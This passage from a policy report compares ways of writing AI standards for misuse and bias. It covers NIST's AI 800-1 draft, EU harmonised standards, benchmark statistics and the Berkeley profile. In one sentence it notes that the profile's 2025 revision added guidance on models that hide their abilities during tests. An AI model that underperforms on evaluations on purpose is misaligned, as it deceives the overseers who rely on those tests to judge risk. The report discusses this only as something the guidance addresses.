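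AI 600-1 had an advantage because it could build on the framework NIST had published in 2023. The institute that wrote AI 800-1 had no comparable document on misuse to start from. It received comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST, and issued a longer second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), six months after the first.

NIST seems not to have published a final version, and the evidence for this is reasonable but not conclusive. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends on 15 March 2025, when comments closed. In a note added in March 2026 to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, Werner (2024) still describes the document as a draft, but the note gives its status as of August 2025.

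The guideline most likely stalled because the president changed. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it five days after the second draft came out. Its subject was still a priority, since the institute's new remit put biological and cyber misuse first. A single-risk document can be quick to start, but it can also be easily abandoned if it depends on one administration's order.

The lack of a final version of AI 800-1 matters less than it would for a European standard. AI 800-1 would be voluntary even when final, and a developer can follow the draft if it finds the advice useful. A company that follows a draft European standard gets no presumption of conformity.

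SP 1270 took nine months from draft to final text, even though NIST added a section on discrimination law in response to comments. It addressed only one concern but covered many uses of AI. There are too few projects to separate the effect of a short list of risks from other factors. The dates are consistent with short lists being slightly faster, but they don't show that misuse standards generally arrive sooner.

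### Separate teams

A standards body could avoid choosing an order by working on both subjects at once. Suppose it wants one standard on misuse and another on bias, and a full team needs 12 months to write either. For the last row, suppose also that work on common methods takes three months and cuts the time needed to write each later standard to nine months.

| Plan | Misuse standard ready | Bias standard ready |
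|---|---|---|
| One team, misuse first | Month 12 | Month 24 |
| One team, split in half | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| Two full teams | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| One team, common methods first, then misuse | Month 12 | Month 21 |

Splitting one team between the two standards delays the misuse standard by a year and doesn't bring the bias standard forward. Parallel work helps only if the second team adds people. But experts aren't interchangeable. If half the team are virologists and half are employment lawyers, putting everyone on misuse won't finish that standard in 12 months, and the lawyers would be more useful working on bias from the start.

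Europe ran the code and the harmonised standards as separate tracks, which let the code go ahead while JTC 21 fell behind. JTC 21 itself was probably more like the split team, because its experts were working on ten requested areas at once. The small drafting group of October 2025 brought experienced people together, but they had six drafts to finish.

Separate tracks can also end up on different schedules. The duties on general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, while those on high-risk systems were postponed. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Developers of these models therefore have an early code but no standard that gives a presumption of conformity. Makers of hiring tools, which count as high-risk, have been promised that presumption, but most of the standards they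 need to get it are missing.

Discrimination by a general-purpose model can be left out of both standards, because the provider may decide it isn't a systemic risk and the employer may be unable to fix the model. The teams writing the two standards could reduce such gaps by exchanging lists of what each expects the other to cover, which would take little work compared with writing either standard.

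Openness also needs attention on both tracks. The code's drafters published three full drafts. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of harmonised AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A long consensus process doesn't necessarily let outsiders see how the committee made its choices.

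### Common methods first

The other way to avoid choosing is to begin with methods that any later standard could use. In early 2026 NIST published two documents of this kind. AI 800-2, a draft from the testing centre then called CAISI, covers automated benchmarks for language models. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes the draft's guidance in three stages. Evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, then choose a benchmark and say whether it measures this directly or by proxy. Next, they should fix the test conditions. Internet access matters a great deal because a model may find the answers online, and allowing more reasoning can raise its score. Finally, they should report how uncertain the result is and avoid claims that go beyond it.

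An evaluator could apply all of this to biology or bias. The evaluator would have to admit that virology questions are a substitute for testing whether a model would help an attacker, and that questions about stereotypes are a substitute for testing how it would treat job applicants.

AI 800-3, which deals with the statistics, separates benchmark accuracy, a model's score on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, its expected score on the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). The distinction matters whenever a standard sets a threshold.

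Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 virology questions correctly. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, the standard error of its generalised accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 74.5% to 85.5%. Suppose a second model answers 152 questions correctly, or 76%, and a standard requires extra safeguards at 78%. Only the first model needs them, but a different sample of questions could easily have reversed the result.

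The uncertainty grows if the questions resemble one another. Suppose the 200 questions come from 20 laboratory scenarios with ten questions each, and answers within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3. The 200 questions then carry as much information as about 54 independent ones (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)), and the interval widens to 69–91%. AI 800-3 recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate how much scores vary between questions and between groups of questions. The same arithmetic applies to 200 questions about stereotypes written from 20 templates.

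Common methods help some subjects more than others. AI 800-2 acknowledges that automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with stable, checkable answers, and less well for subjective judgements or tasks that involve people. They suit a set of virology questions, but not a laboratory trial with novices or an audit of how an employer uses a hiring tool. Better statistics also can't determine which fairness measure a committee should choose.

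Method documents cover no risks by themselves. A developer could follow both and never test for bias or biological misuse, because neither specifies which harms to test for. Their value depends on later standards that cite them. In the last row of the hypothetical timetable, the bias standard arrives three months earlier and the misuse standard arrives no later. If the common methods took six months and saved only one month on each standard, both standards would be delayed.

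### One document for many risks

The Berkeley profile for general-purpose models, by Barrett and colleagues, covers the common process and a wide range of harms in one document. A developer applies the same nine high-priority steps to discrimination, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The developer also takes responsibility for the tasks it is best placed to do, which could stop the maker of a model and the maker of a hiring tool from each leaving bias to the other.

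The profile can cover both misuse and bias partly because it leaves the hardest decisions to its users. It recommends that developers set a threshold for unacceptable risk but doesn't give a validated number for biological uplift or discrimination. Procedures that cover many harms are much quicker to write than a test for each one.

The document had other advantages. University researchers wrote it, so they didn't need a vote of national members, and nobody gains a legal presumption of conformity by following it. They published the first version in 2023 and the next in January 2025. For the revision, they drew on AI 600-1, tried the guidance retrospectively on newer models and mapped it to the final AI Act. A standards committee could use such a profile as a first draft and assign separate teams to develop the tests it lacks.

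### When an early standard goes out of date

Even the Berkeley profile soon needed revision. In the 2025 version, Barrett and colleagues replaced most uses of their main term for the systems they covered, to focus more on the underlying models. They also expanded the guidance on models that hide their abilities during tests. Ziosi and colleagues describe a larger problem with ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, two international standards from 2023 on AI risk and AI management. Both mainly cover systems with a narrow purpose, though general-purpose chatbots were already in wide use when the standards came out. The basic procedures are still useful, since the Berkeley profile builds on 23894, but developers need further guidance to apply them.

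Numerical thresholds tend to become outdated sooner than procedures. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2024 model scored about 30% and a 2026 model about 52%. If a committee had decided in 2024 to require an expensive trial with human participants for any model that scored above 40%, the rule would have exempted the 2024 model. By 2026, leading models would have passed the threshold, and the test would no longer have helped anyone decide which of them most needed a trial. Developers would have had to pay for a trial of each one or ask the committee to change the rule.

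A threshold based on computing power can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the cost of a given capability falls tenfold each year, as Ball expects, and all of the saving comes from using fewer operations. A capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would then take about 10²³ in 2026, well below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. That may be acceptable for risks that come only from the most advanced models, but a model that can help a novice make a weapon doesn't become safer when newer models overtake it. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, though its officials would first have to notice the danger.

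Drafts also go out of date. NIST's second draft on misuse dates from January 2025, before the largest public laboratory trial of novices began, so its appendix on evaluation can't reflect what researchers learned from that trial. Developers who rely on the draft have no official revision to use instead.

Review dates and separate annexes for thresholds would make updates easier, but someone still has to write them. The Commission's standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may need to extend it if JTC 21 hasn't finished the remaining standards by then. Where CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, JTC 21 will also leave comments from the public enquiry for the next version and start preparing that version immediately after publication. A company could therefore build its compliance system around a text with known faults and, once the Commission had cited that text,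 still benefit from the presumption of conformity.
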